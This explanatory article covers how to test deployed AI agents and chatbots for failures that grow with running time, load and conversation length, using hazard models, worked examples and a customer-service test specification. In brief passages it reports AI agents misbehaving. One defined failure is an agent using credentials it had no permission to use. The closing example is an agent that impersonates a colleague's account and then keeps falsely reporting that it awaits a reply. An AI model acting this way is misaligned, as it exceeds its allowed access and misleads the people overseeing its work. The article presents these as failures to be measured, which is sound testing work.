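# Testing deployed AI systems for failures that depend on running time and load

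## Failure rates, running time and the test window

Reliability engineering is the study of whether a system keeps working for as long as people need it to. For deployed AI systems, such as coding agents, customer-service assistants and driving software, that can mean running continuously for hours or days, often under heavy traffic. Most tests before release are short. A developer sets a task, checks the result, resets the system and repeats this thousands of times. If a system completes a thousand one-hour runs without failing, is it safe to let it run for a day?

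The thousand runs are good evidence about the first hour of operation but no direct evidence about the other twenty-three. Using them to estimate failures over the full day requires an assumption about how the failure rate changes as a run gets longer. Often the assumption is fine, and then short tests are a cheap and sound way to check a system. Sometimes it is badly wrong. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused access to a long-running model after internal use revealed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

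A high average benchmark score does not by itself show that a system is reliable. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) treat such scores as measures of capability. They say a claim of reliability also needs a stated period, stated operating conditions and a definition of failure.

### The basic quantities

A *run* is one continuous operation of the system, from a fresh start until it finishes its work, fails or is stopped. An agent that starts in an empty workspace at nine and crashes at noon has made one three-hour run.

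*Exposure* is the amount of operation during which a failure could occur. Ten runs of three hours make thirty hours of exposure. Exposure can also be measured in units other than hours. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) suggests counting calls for an algorithm inside a larger product, and miles for a self-driving car. The *test window* is the length of operation that testers observe in each run. If they stop every run after an hour, the window is one hour, even if customers will leave the system on all week.

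*Survival*, written S(t), is the chance that a run has not failed by time t. If 80 of 100 runs are still working after ten hours, the estimate of S(10) is 0.8.

The *hazard*, h(t), is the rate of failing at time t among the runs that have not yet failed. If 4 of those 80 runs fail during the next hour, the hazard in that hour is about 4/80, or 5% per hour; the 20 runs that failed earlier no longer count. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, likens the hazard to a speedometer reading, a rate at one instant that may be different at the next. With T for the time at which a run fails, the definition is

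h(t) = P(t ≤ T < t + Δ, given T ≥ t) / Δ, as Δ shrinks to zero.

The *cumulative hazard*, H(t), is the hazard added up from the start of the run to time t:

H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du, and S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

The second formula comes from dividing the run into very short slices. A run that has reached time u survives the next slice, of length Δ, with probability about 1 − h(u)Δ, which for small Δ is nearly exp(−h(u)Δ). The run must survive every slice, so these probabilities multiply, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. At a steady failure rate of 5% per hour, H(10) is 0.5 and the probability of surviving to ten hours is exp(−0.5), about 61%. H(t) can exceed 1 because it is not a probability.

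A *censored run* is one that ended before any failure appeared. If a tester stops a healthy run after one hour, its time to failure is known only to exceed one hour. Every clean run in a fixed-window test is therefore censored. When analysts study one failure mode, NIST advises them to count a run that ends in a different mode as censored at that moment, provided the two modes are independent.

The discussion above concerns the first failure of each run. NIST distinguishes the hazard from the rate of repeated failures, which applies to a service that is repaired after a failure and keeps running. This distinction mostly doesn't matter under the definition of a run used here, because a failure ends the run and a restart begins a new one.

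### Why a constant hazard makes short tests work

Suppose the hazard is constant at λ per hour. Then S(t) = exp(−λt), and a run that has worked for twenty hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has just begun. The chance that n independent runs of w hours all survive is exp(−λnw), which depends only on the total exposure nw. A thousand one-hour runs therefore provide as much evidence about λ as about 42 day-long runs, and testers can choose whichever is more convenient.

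There is a plausible mechanism for this in AI agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, modelled a long task as a chain of subtasks, any one of which can end the attempt. In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model has only one parameter to estimate and is a sensible baseline for identifying departures.

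### Three systems that fail equally often in a day

The usual way to let the hazard change with time is the Weibull model, which has two numbers:

H(t) = (t/s)ᵏ.

The scale s is the time at which the cumulative hazard H reaches 1, when about 63% of runs have failed. The hazard is (k/s)(t/s)ᵏ⁻¹, where k is the shape, so it rises with running time if k is above 1, stays constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. NIST gives the example of a fuel pump with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 8,000 hours. After 4,000 hours, H is 0.5 to the power 1.5, or 0.354, and about 30% of the pumps have failed. Engineers like the Weibull model mainly because it can fit many kinds of data. It also has some theoretical basis, since it describes the time to the first failure among many competing weak points.

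Suppose three AI systems have shapes 2, 1 and 0.5. Each fails in half of its 24-hour runs, so they are equally reliable for a customer who runs them for a day. A tester gives each system 100 independent one-hour runs.

Since half of the day-long runs fail, exp(−H(24)) is 0.5 and H(24) is ln 2, or 0.693, for all three. The model gives H(1) = 0.693/24ᵏ, which for k = 2 is 0.693/576, or 0.0012. Over 100 one-hour runs the hazards add up to 0.12. The chance that every run survives is therefore exp(−0.12), about 89%, and the chance of at least one failure is 11%. The same arithmetic gives a 94% chance of at least one failure for k = 1 and almost 100% for k = 0.5, where the tester can expect about thirteen failures.

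A fourth system cannot fail before hour six. The Weibull model can represent this with an added waiting time, as NIST describes, so that the hazard is calculated from hour six instead of hour zero. After hour six, the hazard is constant, at the level that again makes half of the day-long runs fail.

| System | Hazard per hour at hour 1 and at hour 24 | Chance that a one-hour run fails | Chance of at least one failure in 100 one-hour runs | Day-long failure chance if one projects the first hour at a constant hazard | True day-long failure chance |
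|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising hazard, k = 2 | 0.24%, 5.8% | 0.12% | 11% | 2.8% | 50% |
| Constant hazard, k = 1 | 2.9%, 2.9% | 2.8% | 94% | 50% | 50% |
| Falling hazard, k = 0.5 | 7.1%, 1.4% | 13% | almost 100% | 97% | 50% |
| No failure before hour six | 0, 3.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

More one-hour runs would eventually reveal a failure in the system with k = 2, but never in the fourth system. A hundred seven-hour runs of the fourth system would have a 98% chance of producing at least one failure, because each run includes one hour in which that system can fail.

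Four runs of 24 hours take slightly less total operation than the 100 short runs (96 hours against 100). Each day-long run has a 50% chance of failing whatever the value of k, so four of them have a 94% chance of showing at least one failure for every system in the table. For k = 1, the short runs give about the same chance. For k = 0.5, the short runs are better, with thirteen expected failures against two. For the other two systems, the long runs are more likely to show a failure.

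### When a short window is enough

Short test windows are enough when the hazard is constant and each run starts in a representative state. They overstate long-run risk when the hazard falls over time and understate it when the hazard rises or starts late.

A tester who observes a window w and assumes a constant hazard will estimate the risk over a longer period L by multiplying H(w) by L/w. In the Weibull model, the correct multiplier is (L/w)ᵏ. When a one-hour test is projected to a day, the constant-hazard estimate is therefore 24 times too low if k is 2 and about five times too high if k is 0.5. Overestimating the risk may lead a company to hold back a sound system or pay for needless fixes, but it does not expose anyone to an unsafe system, as underestimating it can.

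If H(1) were above 0.003, at least 95 out of 100 tests of a thousand one-hour runs would contain a failure, so a thousand clean runs make a higher value implausible. With a constant hazard, the chance of failure over a day is then at most about 7%. With k = 0.5 the limit is 1.5%, and with k = 2 it is 82%. For a system whose hazard starts after the first hour, the test sets no limit. The clean runs can't show which of these figures applies, because estimating k requires failures at known times. NIST observes more generally that the precision of a failure-rate estimate depends on the number of failures, not the number of units under test, so five failures among ten units give a more precise estimate than two among a thousand.

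The choice has to rest on other evidence, such as longer runs or knowledge of the mechanism. Logs, open files, stored notes and small rounding errors can all build up during a run, which is a reason to suspect a rising hazard. Wrong credentials and misread instructions tend to end a run early, which suggests a falling one. A system may have both kinds of problem. For many mechanical and electronic products, NIST describes a "bathtub" curve, in which the hazard starts high, drops to a long flat stretch and rises again as parts wear out. A test window that covers only the early part of such a curve can overestimate or underestimate the failure rate, depending on whether the average hazard in the window is above or below the average over the whole period of use.

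The condition about the starting state is easy to overlook. Testers usually begin with an empty memory and an idle machine. If customers begin with two years of stored correspondence, the hazard may be constant in both settings but far higher in theirs. Because the starting state matters, a tester can also measure the late hazard in a short window by saving the system's complete state at hour twenty, restoring it and observing one hour from there. This works only if the saved copy includes everything that affects failure.

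Researchers have not settled how an AI agent's hazard typically changes during a task. Ord found that a constant hazard fitted results from the research organisation METR about as well as a more complicated curve. He later withdrew that hypothesis in favour of a falling hazard, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. But Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves pooled over many tasks cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task. These analyses also measure time by how long a human would need for the task, so even a firm result would not show how an agent's hazard changes over its own running time.

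### The Patriot clock error

There is a well-documented precedent in ordinary software. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to a timing error. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost a little precision whenever it converted the count for its calculations, and the loss grew in proportion to the hours since the last restart. The radar's search area was off by about 7 metres after one hour and 55 metres after eight. Beyond about twenty hours, when the error reached 137 metres, the target lay outside the search area. The battery had been running for over 100 hours. Its designers had expected it to run for only a few hours at each site, and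 a restart of 60 to 90 seconds would have set the clock back to zero. A short test that recorded only hits and misses would have missed the problem, but a test that measured the drift could have revealed it, since extending a straight line through eight hours of data gives the error at twenty hours. Army officials had such data from Israel two weeks before the attack, but according to GAO they did not use them to work out how long a battery could safely run.

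### Four problems that people confuse

The Patriot failure came from running time. People often also say "it worked in testing and broke in production" about problems that have little to do with running time and need quite different tests.

A **rare failure** needs an unusual input or an unlucky draw, and it can happen in the first minute. Suppose an agent mishandles a date format that appears in one task out of 10,000. The chance of including that format is 1% in 100 test runs and 63% in 10,000. Longer runs help only by including more tasks. Pan and colleagues recommend deliberately testing the dangerous conditions, because random tests may rarely include them.

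A **failure that needs long exposure** may be very common once a run is old enough. The fourth system in the table fails in half of all day-long runs, yet adding more short runs would not reveal the failure. Detecting it takes a longer test window or runs that start from an aged state.

A **failure caused by load** depends on how much work arrives at once. Ten thousand users can fill a system's queue in a minute, even if one user could keep the system busy for a week without filling it. Testers have to add traffic to find these failures and keep watching after it drops, because some systems stay degraded after a surge ends (a metastable failure). In field records, load failures are easy to mistake for failures caused by running time. If operators start their runs every morning and traffic peaks in mid-afternoon, the load failures will cluster around hour six or seven of the run. Testers can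 separate the two by starting some runs at noon, because failures that depend on running time will then move to the evening while load failures stay in the afternoon.

A **change over calendar time** occurs in the world or in the product, regardless of how long any run has lasted. A supplier alters a tool, the company replaces the model, or customers begin to ask about a new law. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence of reliability expires when the model, the document collection or the tools change, and that the affected parts then need a new test. *Ensuring AI’s trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, classifies this kind of decay as part of the "wear-out" phase of the bathtub curve. This is misleading for test planning, because a worn bearing fails from hours of use, whereas a model with out-of-date knowledge performs just as badly one minute after a restart as it did before.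 A longer test window before release would not have caught the problem. The remedy is to repeat the test on the current system with current data.

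## Defining the failure, the clock and the exposure in use

Before choosing how long to run a test, the designer has to write down what counts as a failure, which clock will measure the system's operation, and how much customers will use the system. If people settle these points only after seeing the logs, they can make the same system look safe or unsafe.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the classical definition of reliability, which specifies a time period, operating conditions and a failure, does not transfer directly to AI agents, because an agent can reach the right outcome in an unsafe way, people can ask it for almost anything, and the software and data around it keep changing. This is a fair objection to quoting one reliability figure for a general-purpose model. It is much weaker for a single product with fixed tools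 and known customers, because the owner can define what counts as a failure and the conditions under which the reliability claim holds.

### What counts as a failure, and when it happened

The failure event should be defined so that two people reading the same log would agree on whether it occurred. "The agent gives poor service" is too vague for this, but "the agent promises a refund that company policy does not allow" is specific enough. Pan and colleagues want failure definitions to cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong results, so an agent fails if it fixes a bug using credentials it had no permission to use. They also consider a system reliable when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a human. A specification then needs a separate limit on handovers, because otherwise an agent could avoid failure by handing over every case.

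Severity needs to be recorded separately from the failure rate, because ten misfiled folders and ten deleted databases give the same rate. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) also records how many people a failure affects and whether it is discovered at once, after hours or days, or only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Bajaj, an independent researcher, calls failures in the last group silent and classified 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents this way. The sample is small and limited to incidents that became public, but the result is a reason not to rely on alarms to establish when a failure happened.

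The time of a failure can be ambiguous. Suppose a coding agent misreads a setting at hour two, deletes the wrong records at hour five, and an engineer notices at hour nine. In a four-hour test, a tester who checks for the first error records a failure, while one who waits for harm records none. The choice also affects the apparent shape of the hazard. If errors begin at a constant rate but each takes three hours to cause harm, the hazard of harm is zero for three hours and constant afterwards, which makes a system with no ageing problem look like one with a delayed failure.

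It is best to log all three times. The time of the first error is the most useful for finding the mechanism, and the time of the first harm is the most useful for stating the risk to customers. The time of detection depends heavily on how closely people were watching.

The specification must also define recovery. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes a run in which an agent's terminal was stuck for 82 minutes before it recovered. That run would count as a failure under a 30-minute limit on stalls, but only as slow under a two-hour limit. The same study describes two trials in which an agent tried to stop a program it had started but also shut down its own session, because the command matched both. A log might record this as an ordinary exit, so the specification should list which kinds of exit are failures.

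### Choosing a clock

A hazard is a rate per unit of something, and the unit should match the suspected cause.

| Clock | Suspected mechanisms it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Expiring credentials, drifting timers, leaks in background programs | Counts waiting as operation |
| Agent steps (a model call and the action that follows) | A chance of error at each decision, small mistakes that build up | Steps differ greatly in size |
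| Tool calls | Usage quotas, unclosed files, faults in outside services | Misses errors between calls |
| Tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) | A context window, the text a model can take in at once, that fills up | Models divide text differently |
| Conversation turns (a message and its reply) | Forgotten promises, conflicting instructions | A turn can hold one word or an hour of work |
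| Skilled-human task time | Difficulty of the task | Does not measure the agent's operation |
| Sessions served since a restart | Leaks, caches and queues in shared server software | Hides the age of each session |

For failures that depend on the length of a conversation, a token clock measures exposure better than hours do. When a conversation grows too long, many coding agents use *compaction*, replacing the older text with a summary that may leave out something important. *Compiled Agency* (2026), a study of coding agents that write game-playing programs, reports that compaction starts at about 244,000 tokens in OpenAI's Codex and at 143,000 to 168,000 in Claude Code with older Claude models. Only 38 of the 330 sessions it analyzed reached compaction, so almost nine in ten had no exposure to failures caused by bad summaries, however many hours they lasted.

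METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An "eight-hour task" therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of operation by the agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that human task time is a measure of difficulty, and that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The scale also doesn't carry over between kinds of work, since METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for its mainly software and research tasks.

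The same failures can also give a flat hazard on one clock and a rising hazard on another. To convert between hours and steps, multiply:

hazard per hour = hazard per step × steps per hour.

Imagine 1,000 runs of a coding agent that slows down as its project grows. A step takes 30 seconds in the first hour and two minutes in the fourth. Every hour, dropped connections to a remote machine end 6% of the remaining runs.

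| Hour | Steps per run | Runs at the start | Failures | Failure rate per hour | Failures per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 940 | 56 | 6% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 40 | 884 | 53 | 6% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 30 | 831 | 50 | 6% | 2.0 |

(For simplicity, the last column counts a full hour of steps for every run that starts the hour.)

The hazard is constant per hour but quadruples per step. The fault lies in the connection, but an analyst with only the step counts might conclude that the agent makes worse decisions late in a run and start redesigning its memory. If the failures had come at a constant 0.5 per 1,000 steps, the hourly hazard would have fallen from 6% to 1.5%.

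Agents change pace in practice. In *Building to the Test* (2026), Claude runs without an automated checker lasted about 17 to 27 minutes and took 92 to 177 turns. Runs with the checker lasted 65 to 221 minutes and took 212 to 968 turns. Time seems to have grown faster than the number of turns, though the ends of the time and turn ranges may come from different runs.

Testers can find out whether a failure depends on elapsed hours or on the number of steps by adding pauses between steps in some runs. The paused runs will fail after fewer steps than the others if the cause depends on hours, and after about the same number if it depends on steps. This matters because a new model that works twice as fast would double the hourly failure rate if the hazard is constant per step, but leave it unchanged if the hazard is constant per hour.

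### Failure counts without a denominator

Whichever clock is used, calculating a failure rate requires adding up the exposure of every run, including those without failures. Pan and colleagues point out that organisations rarely record this exposure, so they have failure counts rather than rates. Their example is California's records of self-driving tests from December 2017 to November 2019, which list *disengagements*, or exits from autonomous mode. Waymo had almost four times as many disengagements as Zoox (224 against 58), but Zoox's rate per 1,000 miles was about seven times Waymo's (0.593 against 0.083).

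Even a rate per mile would not show which company had the safer cars. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that developers may choose different routes, vehicles and testing strategies, and that California did not design the reports for comparing companies. They treat exposure as part of the evaluation question. A mile on an empty road and a mile in a city centre offer different opportunities to fail, as do an hour an agent spends waiting and an hour it spends editing a live database.

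The reliability of AI agents is usually measured per task. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve reliability metrics, none of which uses run length as a denominator. Their consistency metrics compare outcomes, actions and resource use across repeated runs. The robustness metrics cover faults, changed environments and reworded prompts; the predictability metrics cover whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results; and the safety metrics cover rule violations and the harm they cause. The resource metric includes running time but measures only how much it varies, so an agent that always takes five hours scores the same on time as one that always takes five minutes. Rabanser and colleagues leave the accumulation of errors over long operation to future work.

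A failure rate per task is adequate if each failure comes from something in the task, such as an unusual date format, and customers run the same mix of tasks as the testers. It is misleading when run lengths differ. Two agents that each fail on 10% of tasks look equally reliable, but if one agent's tasks take five minutes and the other's take two hours, the first fails about 1.2 times per hour of operation and the second 0.05 times.

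### Describing exposure in use

Average run length is not enough to describe use, because a few long runs can account for most of the operating time. If 990 runs last three minutes and ten last ten hours, the long runs make up 1% of runs but two-thirds of operating time. A failure that needs six hours of exposure can happen only in those ten runs.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed public figures on how long agents work. The study covers Anthropic's public API and its coding agent, Claude Code, and measures how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat.

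These numbers measure single stretches of work, which Anthropic calls turns, rather than whole runs. A session can contain many turns, so the context and files may be much older than 45 minutes. The figures also cover only interactive use of one product. Anthropic has no reliable way to join separate API requests into sessions, so even it does not know the distribution of run lengths for agents that customers build on its API. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but that total could mean one 20-hour run or a hundred 12-minute runs.

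The profile should also include the number of sessions open at once, which on average equals arrivals per hour multiplied by the mean session length in hours. With 600 arrivals an hour and a mean length of 12 minutes, about 120 sessions are open. Designers should do this calculation for the busiest hour as well as the average one, and record the height and duration of any shorter surge, because a daily average does not show these peaks.

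### What a reset clears

A restart resets exposure to zero only if it clears whatever was building up. Restarting server software closes its connections and frees leaked memory but leaves the database as it was. Clearing an agent's context removes the conversation but not files, credentials or background programs. Persistent memory, such as notes an agent keeps about a customer, survives both.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that ran for tens of hours. The researchers found that after a few hours an agent became less active and often fell into idle loops, even with compaction. They therefore reset the session every hour, telling the agent five minutes beforehand to update its memory files, which carried over. The context is thus never more than an hour old, while the memory files keep ageing throughout the experiment. A tester could use a one-hour window to check for problems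 caused by a crowded context, but checking for errors in the stored notes would require the full period or starting with notes that are already old.

A sensible rule is to count a reset as the start of a new run only if it clears everything that could contribute to the failure in question. Testers should also count the resets, since an agent may lose unsaved information at each one.

Enforced limits on run length can make short tests sufficient. If a product closes every conversation after 30 turns and keeps no memory, a 30-turn test covers the full exposure on that clock. Rabanser and colleagues recount that Microsoft limited the length of Bing Chat conversations in 2023 after long ones went wrong.

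### Comparing the test with use

A test's time limit is often much longer than the time the system actually runs. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) allowed coding agents two hours per session. The median session lasted 3.0 to 11.8 minutes for every model except one, whose median was 29 minutes. Ending early is fine if the work is done, but such short sessions provide very little evidence about how the system would behave in the second hour.

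Telling an agent to work longer does not reliably solve this. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for set periods, from about a minute to several days. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code missed the requested time by a typical factor of 2.9, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex by a factor of 1.2. At a factor of 2.9, a request for eight hours could produce less than three hours of work or about 23. Testers should report the run lengths they observed, including the longest, as well as the limit or the instruction.

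METR's suite is the best-known collection of long tasks for AI agents, but it has few tasks at the longest durations. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a skilled human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR reported in May 2026 that only five take 16 hours or more. Six attempts at each would give 30 results, but from only five tasks. Since May, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. METR (2026) had already found in March that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of the tasks.

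A newer suite has since extended the range. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The 16-hour warning therefore applies to the older suite.

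METR's time horizons help in judging which tasks to give an agent, but even with longer tasks they don't measure how long its software can stay up. Agents usually finish faster than people, and METR stops them at a token and time limit, so a task that takes a person 16 hours may keep an agent running for only a few. METR also chooses tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces, and counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A customer-service system does that kind of repetitive work, and its server software may run for weeks.

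### A filled-in specification

Pan and colleagues recommend writing down the intended function, operating conditions, failure definition, metrics, evidence, monitoring and limits before giving a system more autonomy. The example below adapts this list to an invented customer-service agent for an online furniture shop, with separate entries for clocks and resets.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Chat agent with fixed versions of the model, prompt, refund policy and tools |
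| Claim to test | At least 99.9% of conversations end without a critical failure, under the use described below |
| Failure event | A refund or promise outside the written policy, disclosure of another customer's data, or no reply for two minutes |
| Severity | Critical: disclosure of data, or a wrong refund above $200. Major: any other wrong refund or promise. Minor: a missing reply |
| Date of failure | The turn with the first wrong statement or action; testers also log first harm and detection |
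| Recovery | If the agent corrects a wrong promise within two turns and before the customer relies on it, testers log the error and the run continues. Disclosure of data is never recoverable |
| Handover to a human | Not a failure; reported separately, with a limit of 10% of conversations |
| Run | One conversation, from the first message until it closes, fails or passes to a human |
| Main clock | Turns, because the agent may lose track of earlier promises |
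| Second clock | Conversations served since the server software restarted, because engineers suspect a memory leak |
| Run lengths in use | Median 5 minutes and 6 turns; mean 8 minutes; longest 3 hours and 120 turns. The 2% that exceed 30 minutes average one hour and make up 15% of operating time |
| Load in use | 12,000 conversations a day. On average 500 arrive per hour and 67 are open at once; in the busiest hour, 1,800 arrive and 240 are open. A monthly marketing email brings 5,000 per hour for 20 minutes |
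| Resets | The context clears after each conversation; the server software restarts every Sunday, after about 84,000 conversations |
| Persistent memory | Customer notes survive both resets and can hold two years of entries |
| Expiry of evidence | Any change to the model, prompt, policy, tools or memory format |

Suppose the shop already has a test of 2,000 scripted conversations, each with six turns, empty notes and freshly started server software. Its 12,000 turns are good evidence about mistakes that are equally likely at every turn, but they provide no direct evidence about the fortieth turn, a server that has handled 80,000 conversations, or a customer with two years of notes. The shop can cover the long-running server and the full notes with short conversations that start from those states. For the late turns, it needs longer conversations or saved copies of long ones that it can continue.

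## How agents and conversations fail as they run longer

The furniture shop's scripted conversations stop at turn six, but some real ones reach turn 120. The short conversations can mislead if early mistakes lead to later ones, or if the agent stops applying the refund policy once a conversation gets long. These and other mechanisms predict different hazards, and some are much better supported by evidence than others.

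### Independent errors at each step

In Ord's chain model, a single wrong step ruins the task. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, regardless of what happened before, its chance of completing all n steps correctly is rⁿ. The cumulative hazard is −n ln r, which is close to n(1 − r) when errors are rare.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to show how much small error rates affect success on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, its success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(r) steps. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing 693. On a test of single steps, their scores would differ by less than one percentage point.

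When the error rate per step is constant, the expected number of errors depends only on the total number of steps, however they are divided into runs. Ten thousand steps would include about 100 errors at 99% accuracy and about ten at 99.9%.

### A test of the constant-hazard model

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measures how success declines as tasks get longer, using 10,664 runs across nine models. Six of the models are open, with 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters, and three are commercial. All the tasks are artificial, so that a program can check every answer. In three of the four task types, the model receives a series of operations and must track account balances, follow one variable among distractions, or edit a string of characters. In the fourth, called ToolQA, an agent follows a hidden chain by calling a tool that reveals one link at a time. The tasks are two to 32 steps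 long.

Mittal compared three curves for each of the 36 combinations of model and task: a geometric decline (rⁿ), a straight line, and a sudden drop at a critical length. The geometric curve fitted best in 28. In most of the other eight, success stayed high up to a critical length and then collapsed.

The 28 wins support a constant hazard less strongly than they seem to, because a straight-line decline implies only one kind of gradually rising hazard. They do not rule out other kinds, such as a Weibull hazard with k = 1.5. Mittal also reports that accuracy per step averaged 0.58 in the first third of long runs and 0.44 in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rises within a run.

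If the chance of failure is the same at every step, the ToolQA success rate at 16 steps should be the square of the rate at eight steps.

| Model | Success at 8 steps | Expected at 16 steps with a constant hazard | Observed at 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
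| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | less than 0.01 | 0.13 |

The three strongest models did worse than a constant hazard predicts, and the others did better. All the published rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per entry, so many of the differences could be due to chance, but the result for Qwen2.5-72B is unlikely to be. A tester who stopped at eight steps and assumed a constant hazard would have expected it to succeed about three times in four at 16 steps, but it succeeded about once in eight.

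The fall in step accuracy from 0.58 to 0.44 should be interpreted with caution. In a task such as tracking balances, one early slip can make every later balance wrong even if the model does the later sums correctly. If Mittal's scoring counts those later steps as errors, part of the fall comes from earlier mistakes. Zhao's warning about pooled curves also applies, because averages over many tasks can hide what happens within each one.

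Some of Mittal's other claims don't match the published numbers. Mittal writes that every model fell from near-perfect success on ToolQA, but only seven of the nine completed every two-step task. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite completed 20% of them, and the smallest Llama model never succeeded at any length.

Mittal's projections for longer tasks are more puzzling. Mittal gives a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and projects a success rate of 0.42 at eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is only about 0.02. Mittal may have projected each combination of model and task separately and then averaged the results. For example, if 40% of combinations were perfect and the other 60% had a reliability of 0.35, the mean reliability would be 0.61 and the mean success rate at eight steps would be 0.40. Mittal does not explain the calculation, so this is a guess. If it is right, the projected success rate of 0.24 at 100 steps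 comes almost entirely from combinations in which the model rarely makes a mistake, and it doesn't describe a typical agent.

The absolute success rates are also a poor guide to current systems, because none of the nine models dates from 2026 and they include Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Sinha and colleagues found large differences between models when they asked them to look up and add a list of numbers in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six numbers when it had to answer directly, while GPT-5, which reasons before answering, handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. If the chance of an error is the same at every step, that is about one error per 10,000 steps. At that rate an agent would have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps, although Mittal is right that any r below 1 makes failure certain eventually.

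### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent reads its own earlier work before each new step, so a mistake can affect what it does next. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately easy task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong, so an incorrect total carried over from an earlier turn does not explain the fall.

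To find out why models become less accurate over long runs, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell substantially as that share rose, so length alone does not explain the decline. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too became less accurate after a history full of mistakes. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more of them.

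This is good causal evidence because the researchers set the error rate themselves. But self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning records didn't refer to the earlier answers. Self-conditioning may not affect a current reasoning model, then, but designers can easily test for it by planting errors in a saved history.

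Self-conditioning can raise the hazard only if failure is defined as harm to a customer or a wrong final result. If the first wrong step counts as the failure, the run ends before that error can cause another.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models an agent's run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed at each step. A clean run has a 0.03 probability per step of becoming contaminated. A contaminated run has a 0.05 probability per step of failing permanently, and its probability of becoming clean again depends on how well the agent detects its errors. These numbers are illustrative.

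A fresh run is clean and cannot fail in the first step. If runs never recover, the hazard is about 1.1% per step after ten steps and approaches 3% as contaminated runs accumulate. About 95% of runs survive ten steps. Projecting from there at a constant hazard gives 57% survival at 100 steps, but the true figure in the model is 11%. With a recovery probability of 0.25 per step, the hazard levels off at about 0.5% within roughly ten steps, and the same projection gives 72% survival at 100 steps, compared with a true figure of 64%. A short test therefore overstates long-run survival much less when the agent repairs its mistakes quickly.

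Real agents vary greatly in how well they do this. Wang, Wen and colleagues had an AI model, Claude, read the full records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one example from the paper, set in a simulated software company, an agent needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

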